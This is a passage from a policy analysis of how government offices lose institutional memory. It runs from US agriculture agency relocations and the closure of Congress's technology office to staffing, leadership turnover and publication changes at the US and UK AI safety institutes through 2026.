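By 2021, ERS had 90% of its 2018 headcount and NIFA had 85%. ERS had slightly more economists than before the move, 168 compared with 165. But the number of people with more than two years' service had fallen by 64% at ERS and 78% at NIFA. The 2019 figures probably understate the early losses, because GAO found that the department was slow to record some transfers.

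Output fell and then recovered. Government Executive (2023) reports that ERS published half as many research reports and journal articles in 2020 as in 2018. ERS kept publishing its regular outlook reports because the law requires them and managers gave them priority. By 2021 the number of research reports had returned to about its earlier level. At NIFA, the median time to process and fund a competitive grant rose from 205 days to 235, but the agency handled the next year's proposals faster than in any of the previous five years.

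Predictions made at the low point were too pessimistic, at least by these measures. In KCUR's *These research agencies still haven't recovered after they were forced to move* (2021), Kitty Smith Evans, a former head of ERS, said the agencies' ability to do their jobs "doesn't exist anymore". Eight months later, staffing and output had largely recovered. GAO counted the reports but did not assess their quality, so the later ones may have been worse.

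NIFA's loss of budget staff is more relevant to a small AI office than any of the agency-wide averages. NIFA had eight budget specialists and lost seven of them in one year. The agency pays capacity grants, which support research at state universities. By the end of March 2019, 99% of that year's grants had received a first payment. On the same date in 2020, none of the 454 grants had, although seven replacements had arrived and five budget staff from another Agriculture Department agency were helping from time to time. By the end of May, 98% of the grants had received money, so the departures had delayed payments to universities across the country by about two months.

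The loss of managers also slowed the recovery, because too few remained to make hiring decisions.

GAO had no comparison group. The pandemic, which began six months after the move, probably made the disruption worse at first but helped with recruitment later, since candidates no longer had to live in Kansas City. NIFA hired 71 people into permanently remote jobs between August 2021 and May 2022. The department had also planned from the start to keep about a quarter of ERS's posts in Washington, an advantage that an office losing its whole team would not have.

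Briefing papers written before the move warned the department that 65% to 75% of ERS staff would leave if the agency moved out of the Washington area, but the economic analysis that justified the decision assumed that nobody would. The department claimed savings of more than $300 million over 15 years. GAO concluded that leaving out the cost of departures had probably made this estimate unreliable.

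### Closure

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is probably the best-known example of a government closing a small technical office. Congress created it in 1972 to explain new technologies to its members. By the mid-1990s it had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of roughly $22 million a year. Each study usually took a year or two. A small team ran it with a panel of outside experts and interested groups, and set out policy options without recommending one. Subjects included lie detectors and missile defence in space.

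After Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994, they set out to cut the legislature's own spending. They ended OTA's funding, and it closed in September 1995. Supporters of the closure said OTA's reports often came too late to influence legislation and that Congress could get similar advice elsewhere. Some Republicans also resented its sceptical work on missile defence.

OTA's records survived unusually well. Before they left, staff gathered the office's roughly 750 reports into an electronic collection, which Princeton University has kept online. The staff moved to universities, federal agencies, research groups and consultancies. Much of OTA's knowledge therefore still existed, but Congress had lost the easiest way to use it, because a committee with a new bill could no longer call someone who knew which old report was relevant and which parts of it were out of date.

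Congress made do with several substitutes. The Congressional Research Service could summarise existing knowledge quickly but rarely carried out long technical studies. The National Academies could do these, but worked mostly for federal agencies. Members also relied on think tanks, university experts and lobbyists. GAO was an obvious candidate to take over some of the work, but Congress cut GAO's budget by about a quarter in the same period.

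GAO completed its first technology assessment, on biometric checks at borders, in 2002. It did not set up a dedicated science and technology team until January 2019, more than 23 years after OTA closed. The team grew to more than 100 people within a few years, and its assessments also present policy options. By size and type of work, it has replaced a large part of OTA. But few if any of OTA's staff can have been available to help, and in 2019 GAO published its own handbook on designing technology assessments, work that OTA's staff had done since the 1970s. The new team also answers to the head of GAO, whereas OTA answered to a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, which gave members of both parties a direct stake in the work.

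People disagree about whether Congress still needs OTA. In a 2019 review requested by Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service instead of reopening OTA. House appropriators proposed $6 million to restart the office that year, but the final budget left the money out. Nobody can observe the laws that Congress would have passed with OTA's advice, so claims that the closure led to worse legislation are mostly inference. It is much easier to document how long Congress went without a replacement of similar size.

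### Separating memory from everything else

When an experienced official leaves, the office loses that person's knowledge and has a post to fill. Colleagues have to cover the work, and may be angry or anxious about what caused the departure. If new leaders caused it, they have probably changed the office's priorities as well. All of this can reduce output in the same month, and most studies measure only the combined effect.

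The relocation shows the problem well because GAO also reported figures for morale. Scores for staff engagement and satisfaction fell from 67 to 37 at ERS and from 45 to 20 at NIFA in 2019. By 2021 they had risen to 79 and 70. Morale, staffing and output had largely recovered by then, but experience had not. One explanation is that vacancies and low morale caused most of the fall in output, and lost knowledge mattered less than people feared.

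That explanation is convincing for grant processing, where rules and software guide much of the job, but less so for research. An economist who doesn't know that a colleague tried a method in 2014 and found it misleading can still publish a report on time. The damage would appear as repeated work or an avoidable error, and GAO measured neither. The public servants whom Stark and colleagues surveyed did report such waste, but the survey didn't measure its cost.

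Spenkuch and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of morale. They followed individual procurement officers through changes of president and found that contracts ran further over budget when the officer's party was out of power. The officers had stayed in their jobs and presumably knew as much about contracts as before, so lost knowledge is an unlikely explanation. The researchers thought lower motivation was the probable cause. If politics can reduce performance even when nobody leaves, researchers who find worse performance after both an election and a wave of departures cannot attribute the whole difference to lost knowledge.

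An experiment to isolate the effect of losing institutional memory would replace some experienced staff with equally able and motivated newcomers, with no gap between departures and arrivals and no change in the office's priorities. No government is likely to run that experiment, but agencies could still learn something by measuring things that depend more directly on memory. An AI testing office could record how often staff repeat an experiment because they did not know about the first one, or how long a new tester takes to reproduce an old result.

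### What carries over to a few dozen specialists

The case of NIFA's budget team is probably the most applicable to AI offices. Nearly everyone with a particular skill left at once, and the work that depended on them stopped. NIFA could borrow budget staff from a neighbouring agency and hire others from a fairly large pool. An office that loses its only experts in testing models for biological risks may have no agency to borrow from and far fewer candidates to hire.

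For the same reason, the recovery at ERS is an optimistic guide to how an AI office would recover. Universities train thousands of economists in similar methods, and a newcomer can read decades of published work in the field. Much of the skill in testing AI models is newer and less well documented. ERS also had a legal duty to publish certain reports, so its depleted staff knew what to protect first. An office whose tasks come from a press release or an executive order has less to guide that choice.

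Sasse estimated that most people become fully productive after around a year in a job and stay that way for around three years. He cited no source, and technical specialists may differ. If the estimate is roughly right, someone on a 12-month loan to the British AI institute would leave just as they became fully productive, and someone on a 24-month loan would have about one fully productive year there.

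The cost of a new department in pounds is almost no guide to what a small office would spend, since it may need little more than a new website and some laptops. The rule of thumb about productivity is easier to apply. In an office of 30, a fifth of the staff is six people. If each loses 20% of their productivity for ten months, the office loses one person's work for a year. That would be a modest loss if the reorganisation is useful, and it is a reasonable minimum estimate for a reorganisation in which nobody resigns.

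After an ordinary change of American president, career leaders were the most likely to leave, and most of the staff below them stayed. This pattern is more useful to an AI office than the percentages, which should not be used as a forecast. A small office may have only one or two career senior executives, so an extra 1.6 percentage points of risk will usually make no visible difference. On this evidence, an AI office can expect to keep most of its testers after an election if nobody dismisses them and their contracts do not run out. Those conditions are far from certain for staff on probation or fixed-term contracts.

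The size of the Brazilian effect is unlikely to apply to AI offices, since a standard deviation in school tests has no counterpart in model evaluation. The contrast between municipal schools and other local schools is more relevant, because scores fell only where the mayor controlled the school. If AI offices follow the same pattern, the damage from a change of government will depend heavily on how far down the hierarchy new leaders can replace people, and an office where they replace only the director should keep most of its working knowledge.

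## What did the US AI Safety Institute lose between 2023 and 2026?

As far as outsiders can tell, the US AI Safety Institute has lost directors much faster than it has lost testers. Three directors left between February 2025 and July 2026, one after about four days. But in July 2026 the office was still testing new models, and Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety since 2024, was still in his post. The clearest loss of expertise came that September, when Christiano joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI and withdrew from all of the office's model evaluations. By November 2026 the office had also changed its name twice, stopped publishing its test results and begun to report informally to the White House.

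### The first team

The U.S. Department of Commerce named Elizabeth Kelly the institute's director and Elham Tabassi its chief technology officer in February 2024, and later added five more leaders. One was Adam Russell, who ran an AI division at the University of Southern California and had spent more than a decade managing research programmes for government agencies. Mark Latonero, who led international work, had earlier helped NIST with its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

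Christiano was in charge of the tests and was to focus on abilities that matter to national security. He had already started a project to evaluate companies' models from outside, which later moved to the non-profit METR. Few people had done such work by 2024, so the institute probably relied heavily on his experience.

President Trump revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI as soon as he returned to office in January 2025, but this did not abolish the institute. Kelly announced her departure early in February, according to *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025). Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, had left at the start of the year to run a private standards body, so neither the institute nor its parent agency had a permanent head. The administration also left the institute's staff out of that month's international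 AI summit in Paris.

In a farewell post, Kelly wrote that no other group in the US government could match the institute's technical skill. Departing directors tend to praise their teams, but if she was right, the institute could not borrow equally skilled replacements from elsewhere in government.

### How many of the 497 dismissals took place?

On 19 February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, about 15% of its roughly 3,400 employees. The list included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the CHIPS programme, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. The plan was part of a wider effort to shrink the federal government by dismissing probationary employees. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* notes that probationary employees include recently promoted staff, so the plan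 threatened some experienced officials as well as newcomers.

The institute looked especially exposed because, according to Meyer, most of its staff were still on probation. Axios wrote that the cuts meant the institute "is gutted", and Meyer wrote a day later that it seemed "effectively done for". Both articles appeared when the dismissals were still only a plan, so reading them without the later articles gives the wrong idea of what happened.

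NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 15% of the planned number and 2% of its workforce. Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025) dates the dismissals to 3 March. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) and Axios (2025) agree that 42 of the 73 were CHIPS staff, so at most 31 could have come from the AI Safety Institute.

The real number was probably much lower. Neither outlet linked any of the 31 to the institute, and Axios added, "No technical staff were included." That sentence follows the CHIPS figure, so it might refer only to those 42 people. But a few months later, Axios described the institute as having narrowly avoided major cuts. NIST probably dismissed none of the institute's testers, though it may have dismissed a few people in other roles.

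It isn't clear why the plan shrank. Legal risk may have shortened the list. A federal court in California had just ruled that the government's personnel agency had no authority to order other agencies to fire people, and the personnel agency had rewritten its guidance. But the ruling dealt with a handful of agencies other than NIST, and one dismissed NIST employee complained that NIST "apparently doesn’t believe the court order applies to it". NIST may also have argued successfully to keep its technical staff.

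A count of dismissals leaves out people who resigned because they expected to lose their jobs. The institute's staff spent nearly two weeks expecting to lose theirs, and many could easily have found better-paid work. If a tester left for an AI company that March, the institute lost the same knowledge as it would have through a dismissal, but the tester would not be counted among the 73.

### A new name and much the same tests

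Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025. He had praised NIST at his confirmation hearing as "an essential hub of knowledge of the American government". He argued that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and had held innovators back, and he did not present the change as a cut. The Commerce Department's *AI Safety Institute* page describes the change as a reform that would help the department use its scientific resources.

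Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that the new centre kept the institute's work on guidance, voluntary agreements and testing. The centre also gained the job of opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

In March 2024 Kelly gave a prominent place to watermarking, which means marking AI-generated content so that people can identify it, but Nextgov's account of the new remit does not mention it. If the centre dropped that work, the people who understood it had less reason to stay or to keep their knowledge current. Latonero's contacts abroad may also have weakened, since regulators are less comfortable working with an office that lobbies against their countries' rules. Neither loss is certain. Both would follow from a change in what the government wanted, and staff would still know how to do the work they had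 been told to stop, at least at first.

Testing continued. CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in September 2025, and another of DeepSeek's V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. These reports show that, for almost a year after the renaming, the office could still choose a model, test it and write up the results. A weaker team could also produce such reports, so they don't show whether the work was as good as before.

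### Collin Burns's four days

The two main accounts of Collin Burns's appointment as director in April 2026 disagree about whether he had started the job and who decided against him. Ian Duncan of The Washington Post, in a story summarised by the newsletter Ben's Bites, cited sources who said the White House had pushed Burns out after four days as head of the centre. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), published in the conservative Daily Signal, reports that the Commerce Department picked someone else while Burns was still being onboarded. The Daily Signal later removed from its story a statement that Burns would leave the centre.

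The accounts of the timing are easy to reconcile, because a new director is often still completing paperwork during the first week in post. It is harder to establish who made the decision. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had chosen to move in a different direction, and gave no further reason. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* and The Next Web both say that the administration removed Burns because of his ties to Anthropic, where he had recently worked. They may be repeating the Post, but the explanation is plausible because Anthropic was then in a public dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models.

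On either account, the institute lost knowledge it had been about to gain. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI and would have known how they train and test their models, which would have helped the institute understand what the companies told it. Other researchers at AI companies may also have decided that a government job was not worth the risk, although nobody has measured this.

The department chose Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. A spokesman said Fall would bring the "scientific leadership" the centre needed.

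### A missing web page and unpublished results

In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* and The Next Web both report the removal. OpenAI and Anthropic had made agreements with the office earlier, for a total of five companies.

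Neither outlet suggests that the department cancelled any agreement, and The Next Web still described the office as a partner of leading developers in July. Staff presumably kept copies of the documents, but outsiders such as congressional staff or researchers could no longer check what the companies had agreed to. A public page also makes it a little harder for either side to let an agreement lapse quietly after its negotiators have left.

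A more serious loss came in June, when, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. This followed an executive order of 2 June on AI and cybersecurity. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cyber defences and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the United States ahead in AI. The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and let the NSA director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI as national-security concerns grew.

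Secrecy is therefore the most likely motive, since a detailed public report on what a model can break into might help an attacker choose a tool. But members of Congress were still asking in August why the reports had stopped, so any explanation the administration had given them had evidently not satisfied them.

The best-documented objection came from the president's own party. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote on 26 June to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP. He accepted that the government had to protect critical infrastructure and that the NSA had expertise CAISI needed. But he objected to the secrecy, arguing that open findings help other researchers build better tests and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He asked the White House to let CAISI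 work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible".

Budd's argument is most convincing for models like DeepSeek's, which anyone can download. Attackers can test those models themselves, so they learn relatively little from a government report, while a company planning to use one may learn a good deal. The argument is less convincing for an unreleased American model, because the government may know about a danger before anyone else does.

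Senator Ted Budd's office made the letter public on 30 June with *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The centre had still not resumed publication by early November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. *White House Cybersecurity Official Is Out* (Sexton, 2026) reports that Cairncross, one of the two people Budd had asked to reverse the policy, left the government that month.

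The halt left unpublished results without an outside backup, though it erased nothing by itself, since they can still sit safely in the office's files. The reports of Congress's old technology office survive because copies existed outside it. If CAISI's successor loses a report from late 2026, there may be no outside copy to recover. Staff who write only for colleagues may also explain less, since their colleagues already know why they chose a particular test. The office did keep some outside partners, and news of its July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute became public, so the halt may have exceptions.

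### The office in July 2026

Fall resigned on 20 July 2026, after about three months in the job. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) first reported the resignation, and the Commerce Department confirmed it the same day. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head while continuing to run NIST.

A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. That may be true, but the department's April statement called Fall "the next Director" and did not mention a time limit. The department also expected to name a successor within weeks, but had not done so sixteen weeks later.

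Fall had held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials about the company's Mythos model, so he would have left with some knowledge of those discussions and the people involved. This loss was fairly small, because the technical staff who tested the models presumably knew more about them than he did.

Transformer's July article has the best evidence that the office was still functioning. Two people familiar with CAISI said it was testing frontier models and doing research, as it had since the Biden administration. According to the article, which identifies Christiano as head of AI safety, many people considered the technical staff among the strongest in Washington. Anonymous sources close to an office may be inclined to defend it, but these two were not flattering about its importance.

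Transformer's main criticism was that nobody had to listen to the office. CAISI seems to have done model testing days before the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but its findings apparently had little influence compared with the views of the president's senior advisers and several business leaders. Such an office may be of limited use even if it has kept all its institutional memory.

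Transformer also found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their new models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by CAISI. Lost skill could explain the difference, but so could a smaller team, less computing power, or a habit of reporting findings to companies privately.

The American office has a much smaller budget than its British counterpart, though published figures differ because they include different funds. ABC News puts the American budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million and says the British institute has almost six times as much. The higher American figure includes half of a $10 million loan that the office is spending over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology.

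| Source | American office, per year | Ratio | Implied British budget, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News | $10 million | About 8 to 1 | About $80 million |
| Transformer | About $15 million | Almost 6 to 1 | A little under $90 million |

The two accounts therefore agree fairly well about Britain. The six-to-one ratio better reflects what the two offices could spend in 2026, while eight-to-one better reflects what they could spend after the loan runs out, if nothing replaces it. On these figures, the £360 million that News Times reported for the British institute would last between five and six years, at about $1.30 to the pound.

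Transformer also says that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. The British institute has roughly 100 people, which implies no more than about 33 at CAISI. These numbers don't show that the American office has shrunk, but they suggest it has few spare staff, since an office of that size may have only two or three people who know how to run a particular kind of test.

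### Christiano's move to OpenAI

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee that oversees safety across the company. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes him as joining the boards of both the non-profit and the company, but the foundation's announcement lists him only as a non-voting observer on the company's board.

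The announcement still listed Christiano as a senior technical adviser at CAISI, but a note said that in this role he would take no part in any matter involving OpenAI or in any model evaluation. Two months later, Patel (2026) introduced him in *Paul Christiano* as head of the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit he had founded, and as the institute's former head of AI safety. He may still advise the government on other subjects.

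The restriction is reasonable because the office tests models from OpenAI and its competitors, and those competitors would not want an OpenAI board member to see their unreleased products. But the Commerce Department originally hired Christiano to design and run model evaluations. Although his former colleagues can still reach him, he has agreed not to help with that work, which is where they would most want his help.

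How much the office lost when Christiano left depends on what he had taught the others. He worked there for more than two years while the testing continued, long enough to teach a small team his methods. His judgement about unusual results would be harder to teach. The office may have lost only a little if it started planning for his departure early, but it lost much more if everyone still consulted him on difficult cases in July.

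Much less information is available about the other testers. The Associated Press story mentions departures from the centre but gives no names, numbers or destinations. This is the biggest gap in the evidence about the institute.

### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

The second renaming followed Executive Order 14434, the September 2026 order on "super intelligence", which also replaces "AI" with "SI". Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, says it covers official communications and documents other than statutes. Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* lists websites, reports and policy documents, and also says existing laws are unchanged. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, calls the new phrase the government's "preferred term", which sounds milder than the ban in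 Mills's title.

Trump justifies the new term as more accurate. "It's not artificial, it's super," he said on 4 December. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that he has also called people who don't use the term "the enemy", but that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

NIST complied quickly, and by the afternoon of 30 September it had retitled its main web page on AI, which dates from 2017, as "Super intelligence". The U.S. Department of Commerce page still links to the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name, and some of its link addresses still contain "artificial-intelligence". Whoever made the change seems to have replaced the heading and left the older material in place. Carrying out the order this way does about as little harm to institutional memory as possible.

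The order also makes old records harder to search, both because the word for the subject has changed and because the new word already had a meaning. Giella points out that AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. That is an important subject for an office that studies dangerous AI. Someone who searches its files for the word in 2028 may find papers about that possibility mixed with routine reports on chatbots.

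The office had become CAISI by early November. There is no sign that NIST deleted technical files or stopped a test because of the new wording.

### Closer to the White House

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. The story cites two anonymous former government officials and does not identify the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. Its statement promised continued American leadership and referred to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had announced a month earlier (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The reporting arrangement probably exists, but its terms are unknown.

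Critics fear that political officials could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy. The worry is reasonable, but the White House evidently did not need the new reporting line to control what CAISI published. In June, months before news of the change came out, the administration had already stopped the office from publishing.

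Other observers think closeness to the president could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money. Transformer's account of the export controls supports the point about prominence. People with access to the president, rather than the experts, made that decision, so testers who can brief the White House directly may have more influence on the next one. OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give the office more money and support. By November, however, the office's appropriation was still $10 million and it still had no permanent director.

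An informal channel also depends heavily on the people at each end. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* reports that Susie Wiles, who had coordinated the agencies working on AI for about eight months, is no longer the White House chief of staff. Cairncross has also left. If CAISI gained influence through people like them, it has to start again with their successors, possibly without a written record of what the previous officials agreed.

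### What the office has lost

In the table, a loss is documented if a named organisation or consistent reporting establishes it, and probable if known events make it likely but nobody has measured it. The available evidence contradicts some of the losses listed as unproven.

| Status | Possible loss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | Stable leadership | Kelly and Fall left, Burns lasted days at most, and the office had no permanent director in November 2026 |
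| Documented | Christiano's help with model evaluations | The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would take no part in them |
| Documented | Public access to new test results | Transformer and ABC News report that publication stopped |
| Documented | The public description of three testing agreements | The Commerce Department removed it in May 2026 |
| Probable | Some testers' tacit knowledge | The Associated Press reports departures but gives no names or numbers |
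| Probable | Some contacts in companies and the White House | Fall, Wiles and Cairncross all left their posts |
| Probable | Quick searches of older records | The office has had three names, and the term for its subject has changed |
| Unproven | Expertise in watermarking | The subject is missing from Nextgov's account of the 2025 remit, but nobody has reported what happened to the staff |
| Unproven | The testing agreements themselves | The web page disappeared, but cooperation with developers continued |
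| Unproven | Internal files and old test data | There are no reports of deletion |
| Unproven, and contradicted for mid-2026 | The ability to test frontier models | Transformer's sources said in July that testing continued |
| Unproven, and probably false | A mass dismissal of testers in 2025 | NIST dismissed 73 people, not 497, and Axios reported no technical staff among them |

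## What changed when the UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute?

Britain's institute probably lost little institutional knowledge when it changed its name in February 2025. It gave up any work on bias, but it kept studying how AI affects society and has grown a great deal since. The more serious losses came in 2026, when its chief scientist left and its chief technology officer stopped working there full-time, although both agreed to keep advising it.

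### Four names in under two years

The institute began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, and became the AI Safety Institute that November. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* describes its purpose as the same under all three names. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee that the last change would give the taskforce a more permanent structure. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, stayed on as chair, and the taskforce's outside advisers went on to advise the institute, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

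In the institute's third progress report, published in February 2024, Hogarth counted 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. He also reported that the team's combined experience of working on the most advanced AI had risen from 150 years to 168 in about two months. Few AI offices have tried to quantify what their staff know, but this figure is a poor measure of institutional memory because an office could raise it by replacing its own veterans with outsiders who have worked in the field longer.

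Two well-known researchers had already left by then. David Krueger returned to academia after six months helping to set up the organisation. Rumman Chowdhury, whom the taskforce had announced as a research director in October 2023, agreed to find other ways of collaborating. Chowdhury is known for work on bias in algorithms, so the institute may have lost some of its expertise on bias a year before it formally dropped the subject.

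### What the institute dropped, and what it added

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's first parent department, set out the original remit in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Early tests would cover misuse by criminals and other attackers, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control. The effects on society included privacy, manipulation, trust in democracy, biased outputs and discrimination. DSIT also suggested that the institute might develop ways to check training data for bias.

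The UK government announced the new name in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Freedom of speech had not been one of the four areas, so bias is the only subject the announcement clearly removed. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society.

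The government also insisted that the institute's work "won't change". In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the founding document, but it may accurately describe what staff were doing. When Hogarth listed the institute's tests in February 2024, the societal ones concerned how talking to AI systems affects people and what tasks people use them for. He did not mention bias, so work on it may have dwindled long before the government announced that it had ended.

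Kyle told Parliament that other parts of DSIT dealt with bias, through a funding competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and a programme on AI assurance (checking that AI systems work as they should). Neither that statement nor his letter to a Commons committee mentions any staff or test material moving to those parts of the department. There seems to be no public record of how many people at the institute had worked on bias, or what became of any tests they wrote. If such tests exist, they are probably still on file, but nobody has had a reason to update them for newer models.

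The rest of the work on society largely survived. Three months after the renaming, the trade association techUK (2025) noted that the institute was still investigating whether AI could disrupt society or manipulate opinion. Later that year the institute appointed a data scientist for "societal resilience" and a lead research engineer for "societal impacts". Its *About* page still lists Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who joined in early 2024 to lead this work, as research director. *Science* published the institute's study of how AI models persuade people. The *About* page's examples of current research don't include privacy, though the institute may never have done much on it.

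The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the creation of child sexual abuse images with AI. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not the developer lets people download them. These changes added to what staff had to know, and the government announced no offsetting cuts.

Old records are also easier to find than at the American office. The abbreviation AISI fits both "Safety" and "Security", so a search for it should bring up papers from before and after the change. The government's online register of public bodies lists the old institute as closed on 14 February 2025 because its name changed, so anyone who finds the old entry can tell that the organisation continued.

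### How much experience is left?

The institute has grown so quickly that most of its staff are new. In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) said the institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a job advertisement from June 2026, gives a total of about 200 staff, including policy and operations. The News Times figure of roughly 100 probably left out the non-technical staff.

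If the institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and more than 100 technical staff two years later, fewer than a quarter of the later group can have been there in February 2024, even if nobody left. The two counts may define technical staff slightly differently, but the conclusion would hold even with a fairly large error. There appears to be no published figure for how many people leave each year or how long they stay, and the available evidence is mostly about senior people.

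| Person | Main role | Time at the institute or taskforce | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Co-creator | 2023 to August 2024 | Left the civil service |
| Oliver Ilott | Founding director | 2023 to 2025 | Promoted within DSIT, with the institute still in his charge |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | Autumn 2025 to August 2026 | Returned to GCHQ |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | There by February 2024, gone by November 2026 | Unclear |
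| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist | April 2024 to 2026 | Starting a non-profit research group, and advising the institute |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | There by February 2024, full-time role ended September 2026 | Vice-chair |

UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported Rajkumar's departure, which came a month after a change of government. The changes of director since then have been fairly smooth. Ilott became DSIT's interim director general for AI in August 2025, and the UK government's *Ollie Ilott* page still listed the institute among his responsibilities. In June 2026 he was due to host an information session for potential applicants for his old job.

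Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Beaumont had replaced Ilott. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and had worked in government since 2007. He would have known less about the institute's past than Ilott, but he brought contacts in the intelligence services, and Ilott was still close by. Beaumont has since returned to GCHQ, so the institute now has a former director there who knows its work.

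His successor, Henry de Zoete, took over in August 2026, when the institute also made Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer. De Zoete had helped to set up the institute as a government adviser. The UK government's *Nate Burnikell* page shows that Burnikell was head of safety at the 2023 taskforce, before the institute existed, and later led its research unit. The new leaders therefore probably remember the institute's early decisions better than most of the staff do, although UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) presented both as new arrivals and said that Burnikell had most recently worked with DSIT. Both were using the title of director by 30 November, as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* shows.

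The institute has lost more on the scientific side. Irving (2026) wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and moving back to California. He had started a team working on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and it later split into several teams. By the end he spent most of his time advising research groups across the institute. Those groups can carry on with their methods without him, but it will be harder to replace someone who knew what nearly all of them were doing and could tell one team that another had already tried its idea.

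Irving said that the institute had a "deep bench" of talent, which is encouraging, but he was also trying to recruit his replacement from among his readers. His account suggests that the institute had not yet found a successor when he wrote it. The June advertisement for a director described a chief research officer who would lead the institute as the director's equal partner, but UKTN's report on the August appointments named no chief research officer.

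Leung, who had joined from OpenAI and helped to build the technical team, moved a month later. From August 2025 she had divided her time between the institute and Downing Street, where she was the prime minister's AI adviser (Markson, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, 2025). In September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that she would give up both full-time roles at the end of the month because of personal circumstances (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

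As vice-chair, Leung can explain why the institute made a decision in 2024, but she is unlikely to be there when a tester gets a strange result. The institute has therefore kept much of her knowledge of its history and contacts, but less of her help with daily technical work. It is in a better position than the American office, whose former head of AI safety agreed to stay out of model evaluations after joining OpenAI's board.

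### Three prime ministers

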